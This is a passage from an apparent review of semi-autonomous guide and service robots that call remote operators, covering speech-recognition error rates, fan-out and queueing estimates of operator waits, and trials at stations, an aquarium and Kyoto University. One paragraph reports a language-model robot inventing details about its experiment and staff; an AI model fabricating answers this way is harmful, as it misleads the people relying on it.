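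The vocabulary and grammar problem has largely gone. Current speech recognisers are not limited to a hundred words, and a large language model can interpret requests phrased in ways that no developer wrote down. *Multimodal-Language-Model-Driven Interaction and Companionship for Service Robots in Elderly-Care Facilities* (2026) compares a robot that uses such a model with one that looks for keywords. In 90 spoken trials, the language-model robot chose and carried out the right action 84 times, and the keyword robot 44 times. Both did well on explicit commands. The keyword robot failed every time on indirect requests such as "I'm thirsty", which the language-model robot correctly interpreted as a request to fetch something. A robot like this would have no trouble with "Tell me how to go to Kyoto", which the station robot could not handle. However, the 90 trials were ten repetitions of only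 nine instructions, so they show that the approach works but not how well it would handle whatever a crowd might say.

Sound is harder to interpret, although speech recognition works well in quiet conditions. *Articulated Humanoid Head for a Robot Receptionist Capable of Natural Human Interaction* (2026) reports a word error rate of 11.43% when five people with different English accents read a passage to a receptionist robot. This rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words spoken. However, a script read aloud is much easier for a robot to recognise than a request for directions in a crowd.

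Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, tested four leading speech recognisers on existing recordings. Error rates ranged from 19% to 31% on noisy speech, and were much higher on speech from children, older people and people with speech impairments. On recordings of children with a cleft lip and palate, many of them single words or syllables, even the best recogniser had an error rate of 170%. A rate above 100% is possible because these systems sometimes "hallucinate", producing words that nobody spoke. None of the recordings came from a robot in a station, and the worst results involve speakers with marked impairments, so a station robot would usually do better. But it would meet plenty of children, and people often speak to robots in very short phrases, on which the recognisers were especially likely to hallucinate.

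The station robot could not detect mistakes such as hallucinated words. Its most useful trigger for calling an operator depended on the speech recogniser returning nothing. A modern recogniser that nearly always returns something would set off this trigger less often. Many of the calls this prevented would have been unnecessary, because the robot had understood the speaker. In other cases, the robot would mishear the speaker and fail to call the operator when it needed help.

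The best recent evidence from a loud public place comes from the 2025 World Expo in Osaka. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (Lala, Muthukumaran and colleagues, 2026) describes two systems that ran for six days in a pavilion that about 7,300 people entered. In one, a seated android called ERICA had 513 conversations with visitors, usually two at a time. In the other, a visitor talked with two small wheeled robots, one autonomous and the other speaking with a remote person's voice. Both systems used an inexpensive array of four microphones and software that picks out speech from a chosen direction.

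In tests before the Expo, the system got 7.2% of Japanese characters wrong with simulated background noise, slightly better than the 7.9% the researchers measured with a hand-held microphone. These figures come from one speaker a metre away in a laboratory. The researchers could not collect data at the Expo for privacy reasons, so their report that the system recognised speech there in most cases rests on observation rather than measurement. The station trial is a reason not to rely on the laboratory figure, since its recogniser also did well before the public used it.

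Lala and colleagues found that the microphones missed people who spoke quietly. Some conversations also stalled when visitors turned to talk to the autonomous robot, whose own microphones were not in use. Several remote operators, however, said that they could hear the conversation clearly despite the din, which matters for any robot that calls a person because it cannot hear. Requests for help usually go from the robot to the operator, but here an operator who ran out of things to say could press a button marked "Back me up", and the autonomous robot would join in on her side.

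There are still few measurements from real public settings. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (2026) gives a dialogue success rate of 35.7% for a robot in a library scenario, but that figure comes from a single scored conversation in a laboratory room. *Next-Gen Museum Guides* (2025) reports numerous breakdowns caused by a guide robot's limited comprehension, but does not count them. *Casting Everything to Online API Services?* (2026), a survey of speech recognition for robots, notes that even the best systems can struggle with distorted sound and with several people talking at once. People often talked at once at the station, where separate groups often gathered round the robot and took turns.

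All this makes the 21.3% out of date as an estimate of what a robot can understand in a station, and a poor basis for planning a new service. It also weakens Shiomi and colleagues' expectation that people would keep handling most of the language. No source provides a current figure measured in the same way, as the share of visitors' sentences that a robot in a working station gets right.

Language models have also introduced a new kind of error, in which the robot invents its answer. *Why Report Failed Interactions With Robots?!* (2025) collects accounts of failures that researchers seldom publish. One team was building a robot for public transport. The remote operator took too long to type replies to unexpected questions, so the team tried having a language model write them. When asked what it was doing in the vehicle, the robot invented details about the experiment and the people running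 it. The team instructed the model not to make things up, but they were using it specifically to answer questions for which nobody had prepared a reply. The station robot could only give directions that somebody had written in advance, so it could send a traveller to the wrong place but could not invent a destination.

One remedy is to let people report a mistake without speaking. At the station, a visitor who objected aloud had to rely on the same speech recogniser that had just misheard her. The service robot in *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction* (2026) delivered the right item in only 21 of 38 attempts, partly because it misheard orders. Users strongly wanted a way to correct it, and its developers gave them a button. A similar button on the station robot could call its operator, and pressing it would be a much clearer signal than three sets of directions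 in a row. The traveller would still have to realise that something was wrong before she left.

### Station robots today

Companies have kept trying guide robots in stations. The Japanese firm OMRON tested a 30 cm tabletop robot at Shimo-kitazawa Station in Tokyo in March 2019 and moved it to Shinjuku Station that September. It answered questions about trains, fares and toilets in four languages. OMRON's *"New Normal" Railway Station Services* (2020) reports that it took a lot of trial and error to get the robot to hear people over station noise. The company describes the result favorably but gives no accuracy figures.

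In one of several trials in 2026, Singapore's Land Transport Authority tested Olly, a humanoid robot 1.27 m tall, at Little India station for two weeks from 31 August. A journalist from the broadcaster CNA asked it the way to Tekka Centre. Olly needed several prompts before it gave directions on the first attempt, and on the second it heard "Teacher's Centre" and gave directions there instead, according to CNA's *Robot guide Olly stumbles on some directions* (2026). This is the same mistake as sending the bus-stop traveller to the mall, although Olly's software is far newer. Olly did better with directions to a hospital. It named the right exit, turned to face it, offered to lead the way and walked the journalist to the fare gates. Another visitor, a retiree who had worked in robotics, complained that Olly struggled with background noise and recommended a directional microphone. The station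 robot in Japan had a directional microphone and still misheard most of what people said.

Two visitors and a handful of questions are too few to establish an error rate, but they show that a confident mishearing can still happen in a station in 2026, on a weekday morning outside the rush hour. Such mishearings caused missed requests in the Japanese trial and could still do so today, even though the recogniser used there is outdated.

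On the same day, Osaka Metro began testing a humanoid at Umeda Station that uses Google's Gemini model to answer questions about transfers and nearby sights. News On Japan's *Osaka Metro Trials Humanoid Robot* (2026) reports that the company is looking for ways to cope with a staff shortage. ZDNet Korea's *일본 기차역에서 승객 안내 휴머노이드 실증 추진* (2026) describes a simpler trial that the railway company JR East planned for two days in May. Its humanoid would stand behind a fence at Oyama Station, north of Tokyo, and use a sign and gestures to direct passengers to one line's platform, so it would not need to understand speech.

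At Oyama, JR East's research staff were to monitor the robot throughout. In Singapore, a team of officers followed Olly closely at all times (*Robot in Little India MRT station can help commuters find their way*, The Straits Times, 2026). The operator request was meant to replace this constant supervision. There seems to be no recent published trial of a station robot that calls remote staff only when it needs them, and so no recent figures to compare with the Japanese trial's figures for calls and operator time.

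Close supervision makes sense for a first trial of a walking machine among commuters, and an officer who overhears "Teacher's Centre" can correct it immediately. But it takes a lot of staff time. Olly worked two hours a day with several people in attendance, whereas the robot in Japan needed one person, who was in control for a quarter of the time. The Land Transport Authority told CNA that it had no immediate plan to deploy Olly, and one of its deputy chief executives said in May that humanoids could be helping at stations in 10 to 15 years.

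## One operator for several talking robots

The station robot's operator was in control for a quarter of the trial, so one person might be able to run four such robots. Shiomi and colleagues hoped that a few operators would eventually look after hundreds. Several of the same researchers at ATR tried the idea on a smaller scale. *Simultaneous teleoperation of multiple social robots* (Glas, Kanda and colleagues, 2008) describes a laboratory system in which one operator controlled up to four robots while all of them talked with people.

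Earlier work on one operator with several robots dealt with jobs such as search and navigation. It produced a simple estimate of how many robots an operator can serve, but the estimate leaves out how long somebody has to wait, which matters most in a conversation.

### The fan-out equation

Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, estimate the number of robots one operator can serve as

fan-out = activity time / interaction time

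Activity time is how long a robot keeps making useful progress after an instruction, until it stops or receives another. Interaction time is how long the operator spends on the robot each time. If a robot works for 40 seconds after each instruction and the operator needs 10 seconds to give one, the fan-out is four. A car moves only while somebody steers it, so the two times are almost equal and one person can't drive two cars at once. A factory robot may take a day to set up and then run for months, so one person can look after many.

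Interaction time is hard to measure because most of it happens in the operator's head. Olsen and Wood divide it into four parts: checking all the robots and choosing one, recalling what that robot was doing, working out a solution, and entering the command. The first part grows with the number of robots, and the second grows as their situations become more varied. An interaction time measured with one robot is therefore too short for a team of four. The second part is especially difficult with talking robots, because the operator has to find out what a stranger has already said.

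To test the equation, Olsen and Wood had people steer simulated robots through mazes in search of ten targets. One type of robot stopped at the first obstacle, another bounced off obstacles, and a third planned a route around those it could sense. All three had the same controls, so if the equation holds, their interaction time, computed as activity time divided by fan-out, should be about the same. The computed times were similar, at 3.06, 2.77 and 2.88 (in arbitrary units), while average fan-out rose from 1.46 for the simplest robot to 2.94 for the bouncing robot and 5.11 for the planning robot. In mazes with fewer obstacles, the planning robot's fan-out went up to 9.09. Fan-out therefore describes a robot in a particular place, and a manager can infer little about a railway station from a figure measured in a quiet museum.

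The equation held less well when fan-out was low. On a smaller screen that forced people to scroll, the simplest robot's fan-out fell to 1.12 and its computed interaction time rose well above that of the other two. Olsen and Wood noticed that people in this position spent nearly all their time entering commands and very little planning. Fan-out also depended on motivation. Some of the first volunteers, who were paid students, made little effort, and fan-out rose considerably after the researchers switched to races with cash prizes. An operator six hours into a shift may work more like those first volunteers.

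Olsen and Wood measured fan-out by giving each person 18 robots, far more than anyone could use, and counting how many were moving on average. With the planning robots in the first set of mazes, about five were moving and thirteen stood still. This does no harm in a maze search, but a guide robot that stands still may be keeping a visitor waiting.

The station robot's fan-out depends heavily on whether time without a visitor counts as activity. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo use a version of the equation for robots that stay active while the operator deals with them, in which fan-out is 1 plus the ratio of the time a robot can run unattended to the interaction time. The station robot ran for 34,373 seconds without the operator and 11,527 with the operator, which gives a fan-out of 4.0. But there was no visitor for 25,822 of the unattended seconds, and excluding them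 reduces the fan-out to 1.7.

### Why a conversation is different

Many robots can wait for help with almost no ill effect. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates how busy one person would be helping ten robots practise handling tasks, based on how long one robot needed help. On the easiest of four tasks, a robot needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds, so ten would keep the person busy for 8.5% of the time. On the most demanding task, the figure was 30.8%. The paper notes that these averages don't give a maximum for how many robots might need help at once or how long they would wait. But it proposes simply queuing the alerts and pausing the robots that need help while the others carry on.

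*Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019) tested something similar with robots that push objects aside to reach a target. The robots succeeded in 70% of 40 attempts when a person guided one robot at a time, and in 60% of another 40 when the person guided four in parallel. With a five-minute limit on each attempt, twenty scenes take up to 100 minutes one at a time and up to 25 minutes in groups of four. The difference of four successes could easily be chance, and even if it is real, a warehouse might accept it to use only a quarter of the operator's time.

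Visitors talking to a guide robot can leave if it keeps them waiting. At the station, most of the visitors whom the semi-autonomous robot failed to help had left before the operator took over, even though the operator had only one robot to attend to. A one-minute pause will often end a conversation, though it would hardly affect a robot arm's work.

Conversation also makes different demands on the operator's senses. An operator supervising mobile robots can glance from one map to the next and see which robot is stuck. Speech has to be heard as it happens, and two people heard through the same headset drown each other out. Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Teleoperation of Multiple Social Robots*, call this auditory multitasking. Their screen let the operator control one robot at a time and monitor the others in the background. This helps the operator decide which robot to control next,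 but the operator may still miss a sentence spoken to a background robot.

### What a second robot does to the wait

The station figures allow an estimate of how long visitors would wait if several identical robots shared one operator. The operator controlled the robot for 11,527 seconds in total, or about 127 seconds for each of the 91 visitors. This average is a simplification, since some visitors needed no operator and others needed one more than once. Each robot takes up 11,527 / 45,900, or 0.25, of an operator's time.

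In the simplest model of a queue, calls arrive independently and at random, the operator answers them in order, and nobody gives up. The length of a handoff also varies at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. The mean wait is then

mean wait = load / (1 − load) × mean length of a handoff

With two robots, the load is 0.50 and visitors wait 128 seconds on average. With three, the load is 0.75 and the average wait is about 387 seconds. With four, the load is just over 1, so calls come in slightly faster than the operator can deal with them and the queue keeps growing.

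The model overestimates these waits because it assumes that calls keep arriving at the same rate however many robots are already waiting. A waiting robot cannot start another conversation and call again. The formula gives a wait of 42 seconds for a single robot, which would never have to wait behind another.

A model with a fixed number of robots corrects this. With two robots, a call has to wait only if the other robot already has the operator, which happens 25% of the time. The operator then needs another 127 seconds on average to finish. (This is as long as a whole handoff because a call is more likely to arrive during a long one.) The mean wait is therefore 0.25 × 127, or 32 seconds. The same reasoning extends to three and four robots:

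| Robots per operator | Operator busy | Mean wait, simple formula | Mean wait, fixed number of robots | Calls that wait over 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 42 s | 0 s | 0% |
| 2 | 47% | 128 s | 32 s | 21% |
| 3 | 66% | 387 s | 75 s | 42% |
| 4 | 80% | no limit | 132 s | 60% |

With four robots, the queue no longer grows endlessly, but visitors wait more than two minutes on average. With two robots, the average wait looks tolerable only because the operator answers three calls in four at once. The fourth waits about two minutes, by which time the visitor has probably left. The robot's own delay in calling, which at the station was often more than ten seconds, adds to these waits.

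Some of the assumptions make the waits look longer than they would be. In the simple formula, waits would halve if every handoff took the same time. Visitors who gave up would also shorten the queue, though that wouldn't mean better service. Assuming that the robots are busy independently of each other has the opposite effect, because two robots in one station get their visitors from the same trains and tend to be busy together. While both have visitors, each needs the operator 57% of the time, a combined load of 1.15. The mean wait is then 73 seconds, even in the model with a fixed number of robots.

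Shorter handoffs would help more than anything else in the model. If returning control as soon as the visitor had an answer cut the average handoff to 63 seconds, the mean wait with two robots would fall from 32 seconds to 8. Halving the handoff time halves both the chance that the operator is busy and the time left to wait. In a search-and-rescue experiment by Gao, Cummings and Solovey, software alerted operators who had spent too long on one robot, and either suggested switching to another or forced the switch. Forcing a switch in the middle of a conversation would be rude, but suggesting one might work when the visitor already has directions and is only playing.

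### Timing conversations so that they do not collide

An operator serving two robots is idle half the time, yet a quarter of the robots' calls have to wait because both robots sometimes need the operator at once. If calls never overlapped, one operator could serve even three robots with no waiting.

Glas and colleagues tried to reduce these conflicts in their 2008 laboratory system. In 2012 they described an automated method, which they called proactive timing control, that shifts the robots' behaviours so that the robots are unlikely to need the operator at the same time.

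Suppose two guide robots greet visitors five seconds apart. Each is about to ask where its visitor wants to go, and the speech recogniser is most likely to fail on the answer. The first robot asks while the operator listens. If the second asked at once, it would risk a failure with nobody free to help. With its timing adjusted, it introduces itself or mentions the weather first, then asks when the operator has finished with the other visitor. The second visitor's conversation still takes longer, but it seems to be going normally.

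The method requires the robot to predict roughly when it will need the operator. A robot that follows a script can predict that an open question will be risky, but not when a child will hang on its arm. The 2012 system let developers write such scripts, with branches for different replies. The robot also can't stall for long, since small talk can fill ten or fifteen seconds but hardly the two minutes of an average handoff at the station. Proactive timing control therefore suits robots that need the operator briefly and at predictable points, such as to interpret one sentence and choose a reply.

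Glas and colleagues report that their system was effective in simulations and in a laboratory experiment based on real-world interactions. A laboratory experiment is a reasonable way to test whether an operator can follow four conversations, but a poor way to test whether visitors will tolerate sharing an operator, because people who have agreed to take part in an experiment seldom walk away.

Idiap's *Making skilled manufacturing workers more effective through the supervision of multiple robots* describes a 2023 method that applies the same idea to robots sanding surfaces under a worker's supervision. The software estimates when each robot may need correcting and schedules the work so that only one at a time is doing something that requires help. In a preliminary study, this shortened the scheduled sanding time. This is easier with sanding than with conversation, because a robot can leave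 a difficult patch until later without annoying anybody.

### Talking and driving

In *Field trial for simultaneous teleoperation of mobile social robots*, Glas, Kanda and colleagues (2009) gave one operator four robots that talked with people and also moved around a shopping arcade. Conversation needs the operator's attention immediately, whereas most navigation tasks can wait in a queue. The researchers used a single priority model to rank both kinds of demand.

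If one robot is lost in an empty part of the arcade and a shopper is in the middle of speaking to another, the operator should help the shopper first. But always putting conversation first would cause problems in other cases. On a busy afternoon there would always be another conversation, and the lost robot might be left waiting until closing time. Driving problems can also be urgent, such as when a robot has stopped in a doorway or is leading a customer to a shop. Ranking both kinds of demand on one scale makes it possible to weigh such cases against each other.

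Glas and colleagues present the arcade trial as a proof of concept. It is stronger evidence than the laboratory work in one respect, because a single operator was in charge of four robots among members of the public. The trial does not show that four is the right number for another arcade or task. The operator's job there included driving, which can be scheduled more flexibly than four simultaneous requests for directions.

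A robot that is leading somebody can also give its operator more time by going slowly. In Olsen and Wood's mazes, the simplest robots had a fan-out of 2.54 at the lowest speed and 0.89 at three times that speed, because a slower robot takes longer to reach the next obstacle. But people dislike walking behind a slow robot. Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2013) found in *Supervisory control of multiple social robots for navigation* that people tolerate a slow robot better if it entertains them by talking on the way. Talking can therefore make it easier for one operator to handle several robots that are leading people, provided that the robots can talk without the operator's help.

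### Fan-out from the customer's side

Fan-out has to be defined differently when the robots' work is conversation. Olsen and Wood count the robots that are making progress, but Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2011), in *How many social robots can one operator control?*, propose customer satisfaction as an important measure instead. They modelled the human-robot team and studied what operators do while controlling a social robot, then used the results to calculate fan-out and to estimate the team's performance by simulation. Afterwards, they installed robots in a shopping mall and ran a field trial.

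Zheng, Glas and colleagues (2013), in *Designing and Implementing a Human–Robot Team for Social Interactions*, developed the approach into a planning tool. It uses separate models of how long the operator's actions take, how customers and robots interact, and how satisfied the customers are. A simulation combines the three models to estimate the fan-out. Before anyone buys a robot, the simulation can also compare ways of managing conversation flow and assigning tasks to the operator.

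The table of waits above allows a rough version of this calculation. Suppose a visitor is dissatisfied if she waits more than 20 seconds for the operator. One operator can then serve two robots if the station accepts that one call in four will leave a visitor dissatisfied, but only one robot if it accepts one in ten. The unmodified fan-out equation gave four robots for the same robot type and operator. The results differ mostly because the equation leaves out how much waiting is acceptable, which is for whoever runs the service to decide.

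Like the station questionnaire, a satisfaction score can miss people who walked off, and a traveller whom the robot confidently sent to the wrong place may still give a high score. It would be safer to base the number of robots per operator on both satisfaction and correct answers, and to count people who walk off as failures.

### Sharing a group of operators

The waits in the table come from having a single operator. They shrink quickly if several operators share a larger group of robots, because when one operator is busy, another is probably free.

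The Erlang C formula, which telephone companies and call centres use to plan staffing, shows by how much. Let c be the number of operators, a the total load and s the mean length of a handoff. The chance that a call has to wait is

C = B / (B + 1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c − 1)!), where B = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c − a)

and the mean wait over all calls is C × s / (c − a). With one operator, this is the simple formula used earlier. Twenty station robots make a total load of 5.02 operators, so five operators could not keep up.

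| Operators for 20 robots | Operators busy | Calls that wait | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 84% | 60% | 77 s |
| 7 | 72% | 33% | 21 s |
| 8 | 63% | 17% | 7 s |
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 1 s |

Ten operators for twenty robots is the same ratio as one for two, but by the same kind of formula the mean wait falls from 128 seconds to one. Eight operators would probably be enough for most purposes. (Erlang C also ignores the fact that a waiting robot cannot call again, but with so few robots waiting this makes little difference.)

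The gain depends on any operator being able to take any call. An operator in a shared control room would need to know, or be able to look up, the exits and bus stops of every station on the list. The gain also depends on the calls being independent, which is easier to arrange with robots in twenty different places than with twenty in one place. A power cut can make a whole fleet of robotaxis call at the same time, and no ordinary staffing level can handle that.

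Those ten operators were idle half the time, and that idle time is useful in itself. In an experiment by Whetten and colleagues, 48 people, working alone or in pairs, controlled simulated robots that searched for bombs and mines. In the harder version, with 14 robots, each member of a pair controlled over a third fewer robots than people working alone. They also answered 42% more of the side questions that the researchers used to test for spare attention, and reported 27% less time pressure.

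Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out does not always mean worse performance. That is true of the pairs as teams, but the second person added very little to the main task. Pairs found about 30 mines between them, and people working alone found 28. The researchers attribute this to the task, since most mines lay near the buildings' entrances and the rest were hard to find. A second operator should help more at a station with plenty of visitors, where the work would not run out in this way. The workload finding probably carries over better, because listening to strangers through a headset is tiring, and an operator who has just finished a difficult call will find it hard to cope with being late for the next.

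Little research of this kind exists. For *How many Robots is too many?*, Rey-Becerra and Wischniewski searched literature published since 2000 for work on one person controlling several robots. They found 658 records, of which 35 met their criteria. They recommend studying how operators differ.

A single robot that needs an operator 25% of the time still requires somebody on duty all day, as at the station, and any other work that person does must be the kind they can drop within seconds. Twenty such robots need at least six operators on duty, and about eight if visitors are to get help while they are still standing there. These numbers are based on the average over the whole trial, including quiet periods. For the rush hour, a manager should start from the operator's share of the robot's time with visitors, which was 57%. At that rate, twenty busy robots would occupy more than eleven operators,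 and keeping waits short would require more.

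## The aquarium robots that prepared the operator's entry

Robots can keep a visitor talking until the operator is ready, whereas the queueing estimates above assume that the visitor simply waits while the operator finishes with somebody else. *Simultaneous Dialogue Services Using Multiple Semiautonomous Robots in Multiple Locations* (Sakai, Kawata and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial of this approach at Nifrel, an aquarium in Osaka, from 18 to 30 November 2021. One operator looked after two booths near the exit. Each booth had two small tabletop robots, which asked visitors what they had liked and then recommended a souvenir from the museum shop.

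The operator decided when to take over, and the robots did not try to detect trouble. The trial therefore tests the handoff but provides no data on missed or false requests.

### How the operator joined a conversation

A visitor started the conversation by pressing a button. One robot, the assistant, asked about her experiences and preferences, and the other, the proxy, followed up with more detailed questions. The software detected words of agreement or disagreement and picked out the main words of any comment. It could interpret very little beyond that, but it only had to choose among 19 souvenirs.

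After each round of questions, the robots selected three souvenirs and sent them to the operator's screen. The screen also showed a table of the visitor's answers and live video from both booths, and the operator could click on a booth to hear it. She then had a limited time to choose a souvenir and press a button. Sakai and colleagues call this the request button, but the operator uses it to ask the robots for control, which is the reverse of an operator request.

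Before the operator could speak, the robots talked to each other in front of the visitor. In one example, the assistant said it was glad that the visitor liked white tigers too, and asked the proxy to suggest something for someone who likes them. When they finished, the operator's microphone opened automatically and she spoke through the proxy. The exchange gave her time to get ready. It also told her what the visitor liked and gave her a question to answer, so she could start sensibly even if she had heard nothing else. The station robot's repeated question did something similar, but it relied on the visitor to repeat her destination.

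The assistant could also help once the operator was talking. If she pressed the price button, the assistant asked the proxy how much the souvenir cost, and she answered. Other buttons had the assistant make supportive remarks, for when the conversation flagged. In an hour of video from a busy period, the operator used these buttons 2.1 times per conversation. Each use led to about ten seconds of talk, so the buttons accounted for nearly half of her average speaking time.

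Sakai and colleagues also made the proxy sound similar before and after the handoff. Members of the laboratory had recorded all its scripted lines through a voice changer, and the operator spoke through the same kind of changer. After finishing her recommendation, she pressed a button and the robots continued without her.

If the operator did not step in before the time limit, the robots had the same exchange and the proxy gave a prepared recommendation, which avoided an awkward silence. At the station, by contrast, visitors whom the operator did not reach in time often got no directions.

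### How often the operator arrived in time

On the days with an operator, visitors completed 366 conversations, and the operator made the recommendation in 286 of them (78%). When both booths were occupied, she finished the earlier recommendation 194 times and then started the other one in 148 cases (76%). Sakai and colleagues attribute the remaining 46 cases to problems such as an unstable network, or to the operator not being able to start the next recommendation promptly. Those cases account for at most 46 of the 80 completed conversations in which she made no recommendation, and the paper does not break down the reasons for the other 34 or more.

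The average timings show how little slack there was:

| | Operator recommends | Robots recommend |
|---|---|---|
| Before the recommendation, including the robots' exchange | 104 s | 203 s |
| Recommendation | 45 s | 59 s |

If two visitors start at the same moment, these averages mean that the operator finishes with the first after 149 seconds and the robots in the other booth start their own recommendation at 203 seconds. She has 54 seconds to look at the second visitor's answers, choose a souvenir, press the button and let the robots finish their exchange. That is possible, but a network fault or a talkative first visitor could easily use up the time.

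The operator was occupied for 81 seconds per conversation, counting from the request button to the button that ended her turn. That is 23% of the average conversation, which lasted 359 seconds, compared with 57% of the time with visitors at the station. The difference nearly disappears if only the questions and the recommendation are counted, since these took 149 seconds when the operator took part, and her share of that was 54%. Much of the remaining time presumably went on a souvenir photo that the booth offered. The full conversation is still the relevant period for sharing an operator, because a visitor posing for a photo occupies a booth without needing her.

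In the busiest hour, the two booths had 17 conversations. Taking part in all of them would have taken the operator about 23 minutes. She needed some of the other 37 minutes to follow what visitors were saying and choose souvenirs. The shortest gap between the end of one turn and the request for the next was nine seconds, which Sakai and colleagues consider too short to understand the conversation history. They suggest using the Erlang C formula to estimate how many booths one operator could serve. The estimate will be too high unless it includes reading time as well as the 81 seconds per conversation.

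The researchers did not measure the operators' fatigue or how easy the screen was to use, so the trial does not show whether a person could keep up this pace all day. This matters because the booths were open for eight hours on weekdays and nine and a half at weekends.

### What visitors thought of it

The trial had 708 participants, but the analysis covers only 391, of whom 178 were with the operator and 213 with the robots alone. Sakai and colleagues left out people who did not fill in the questionnaire, filled it in more than once, or left partway through. Some of those who left had run out of time or met a technical fault, but as at the station, leaving out people who walk off can make a service look better than it was.

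Visitors who got the operator's recommendation expressed a significantly stronger desire to buy. They were also more willing to recommend the robots to a friend or colleague. Their ratings did not differ significantly on satisfaction, on how well the robots understood them, on how natural the presentation was or on how intrusive it felt.

The paper's abstract nevertheless reports higher satisfaction. This claim rests on the net promoter score, a business measure for which people rate from 0 to 10 how willing they are to recommend something. The score is the percentage who answer 9 or 10 ("promoters") minus the percentage who answer 6 or below ("detractors"). Those who answer 7 or 8 are "passives". With the operator there were fewer detractors and more passives, so she seems to have reduced the number of unimpressed visitors more than she increased the number of enthusiastic ones. The answers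 did differ, but calling this higher satisfaction is misleading, because visitors also rated their satisfaction directly and those ratings showed no effect. Sakai and colleagues suggest that the fun of talking to a robot and having a photo taken hid any effect on satisfaction, which is plausible.

Even the two positive results are uncertain. The p-value for the recommendation answers was 0.012, but with six measures, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a value below 0.0083. Visitors with the operator were also asked a much shorter series of questions, and longer questioning was associated with lower ratings for naturalness. Some of the benefit may have come from reaching the souvenir sooner. The paper also does not report sales, which would be stronger evidence than a stated desire to buy.

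A more serious problem is that conversations could change groups. If the operator had difficulty managing a conversation, that conversation switched to the autonomous condition. Suppose, with invented figures, that the operator has no effect, that 20 of every 100 visitors are hard to please, and that she passes half of those to the robots. Of the 90 visitors she keeps, 10 (11%) are hard to please. If the robots also serve 100 visitors on their own days, 30 of their 110 visitors (27%) are hard to please. The operator would then get better ratings without having improved any conversation. Sakai and colleagues do not say how many conversations switched because of a difficult visitor and how many because the operator was busy in the other booth. Comparing all visitors on operator days with all visitors on the other days would have avoided the problem.

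The trial also cannot show whether the robots' exchange helped, because they held it in both conditions. Sakai and colleagues saw some conversations start smoothly after the exchange, which is encouraging, but a test of the handoff would need a third group of visitors whose operator joined without it.

The fallback worked rather well in the trial. The operator didn't reach a fifth of visitors, but they got the same service as visitors in the autonomous condition, so they lost at most the modest benefits described above. Missing that many visitors is tolerable when the robots can do most of the job themselves.

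### Who decides when to switch

A group at Kyoto University had already built several systems in which one person joined parallel conversations. In *Semi-autonomous avatar enabling unconstrained parallel conversations*, Kawahara, Muramatsu and colleagues (2021) started with attentive listening, in which the user does most of the talking and the software encourages her with short replies and questions. One operator served three users, each at a laptop. The software decided when the operator should switch, unlike at Nifrel.

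The software checked for three problems, in order of priority: ten seconds of silence from the user, unsuitable replies making up more than half of its own replies in a minute, and signs, in what both sides had said, that the user was losing interest. The operator got ten seconds' notice of a switch and the reason for it, and the screen highlighted names of people and places from the conversation. If the operator was busy elsewhere, the software was designed to keep chatting.

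Silence is easy to detect, but the other two checks relied on trained models. The model that judged replies was right 68.4% of the time, and the one that judged interest 70.0%. But if users were interested in 70% of the one-minute segments, a program that always answered "interested" would be just as accurate and would never call the operator. In a study that Kawahara and colleagues present as a pilot, nine students who sometimes talked to the operator gave higher ratings for understanding, smoothness and satisfaction than nine who talked only to the software. A sample of 18 is too small to establish much.

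*Simultaneous Job Interview System Using Multiple Semi-autonomous Agents* (Kawai, Muraki and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that let one interviewer hold three job interviews at once. The software asked standard questions, and the interviewer stepped in with follow-up questions whenever she chose. To help her catch up, the screen showed keywords from each applicant's answers and a score for how relevant, concrete and brief the answers were. Sakai and colleagues write that earlier systems for parallel conversations had no support for the operator, but this one did.

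Thirty students tried both this system and a version without the interviewer. With the interviewer, they agreed more strongly that she had listened to them (4.14 against 3.29 on a five-point scale) and understood them (3.64 against 3.11). They did not find the conversation significantly smoother or more natural. They were also more nervous, which one applicant welcomed as realistic. An interview suits a shared operator because the standard questions have to be asked anyway, so if the interviewer is busy, the applicant gets the next standard question.

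Muraki and colleagues extended the approach in 2023 to guide agents that served several users at once. But leaving the timing to the operator was harder in open-ended conversation. In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) first asked operators to take over whenever they felt that a user had lost interest or the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half never did, even during long silences, and users rated the system no better than the fully autonomous version. The researchers suspect that operators held back because they were new to the system, felt it was rude to interrupt, or could not tell when they were needed.

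They therefore added an operator request. The system prompted the operator when any of four conditions held:

- the user had been silent for more than four seconds
- two of her turns in a row had been very short
- the software had given three stock replies in a row, such as "I see"
- none of its last four replies had shown emotion or asked a follow-up question

Most of these triggers rely on counting, like the station robot's, and the screen could show the operator exactly why she was needed. The last two come from the software's record of its own replies. A run of stock replies often meant that the software had not recognised the user's words confidently enough to ask about them.

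Kawai and colleagues compared this version with a full-time operator and with no operator, with 20 students in each condition. In an eight-minute session, the operator typically took over four or five times and spoke for 18.5 seconds in total, or about 4% of the time. Students rated the prompted version significantly higher than the autonomous one for empathy and interest, but not for naturalness, satisfaction or timing. The full-time operator was rated highest on every measure. Less than 20 seconds of speech therefore made some difference, though the operator had to listen throughout to be ready. One person, who knew the experiment's purpose, operated every prompted session, so a less committed operator might have achieved less.

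Operators at Nifrel, by contrast, stepped in most of the time without needing a warning that something was wrong, probably because of their task. Every conversation reached a point where they were supposed to enter, with three souvenirs to choose from and a time limit, so they did not have to judge whether a stranger was bored.

The students in the 2024 Kyoto experiment knew that an operator was listening, and they could hear the voice change when she took over. In the 2021 pilot, a picture showed users whether they were talking to the person or the software. At Nifrel, posters described the experiment's purpose, procedure and data handling, but Sakai and colleagues do not say whether the posters mentioned an operator. Matching the two voices makes a handoff less jarring but makes it harder for visitors to notice that a person has joined. A light on the robot or a line of text on the booth's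 screen could show this without interrupting the conversation.

### What the operator needs to know

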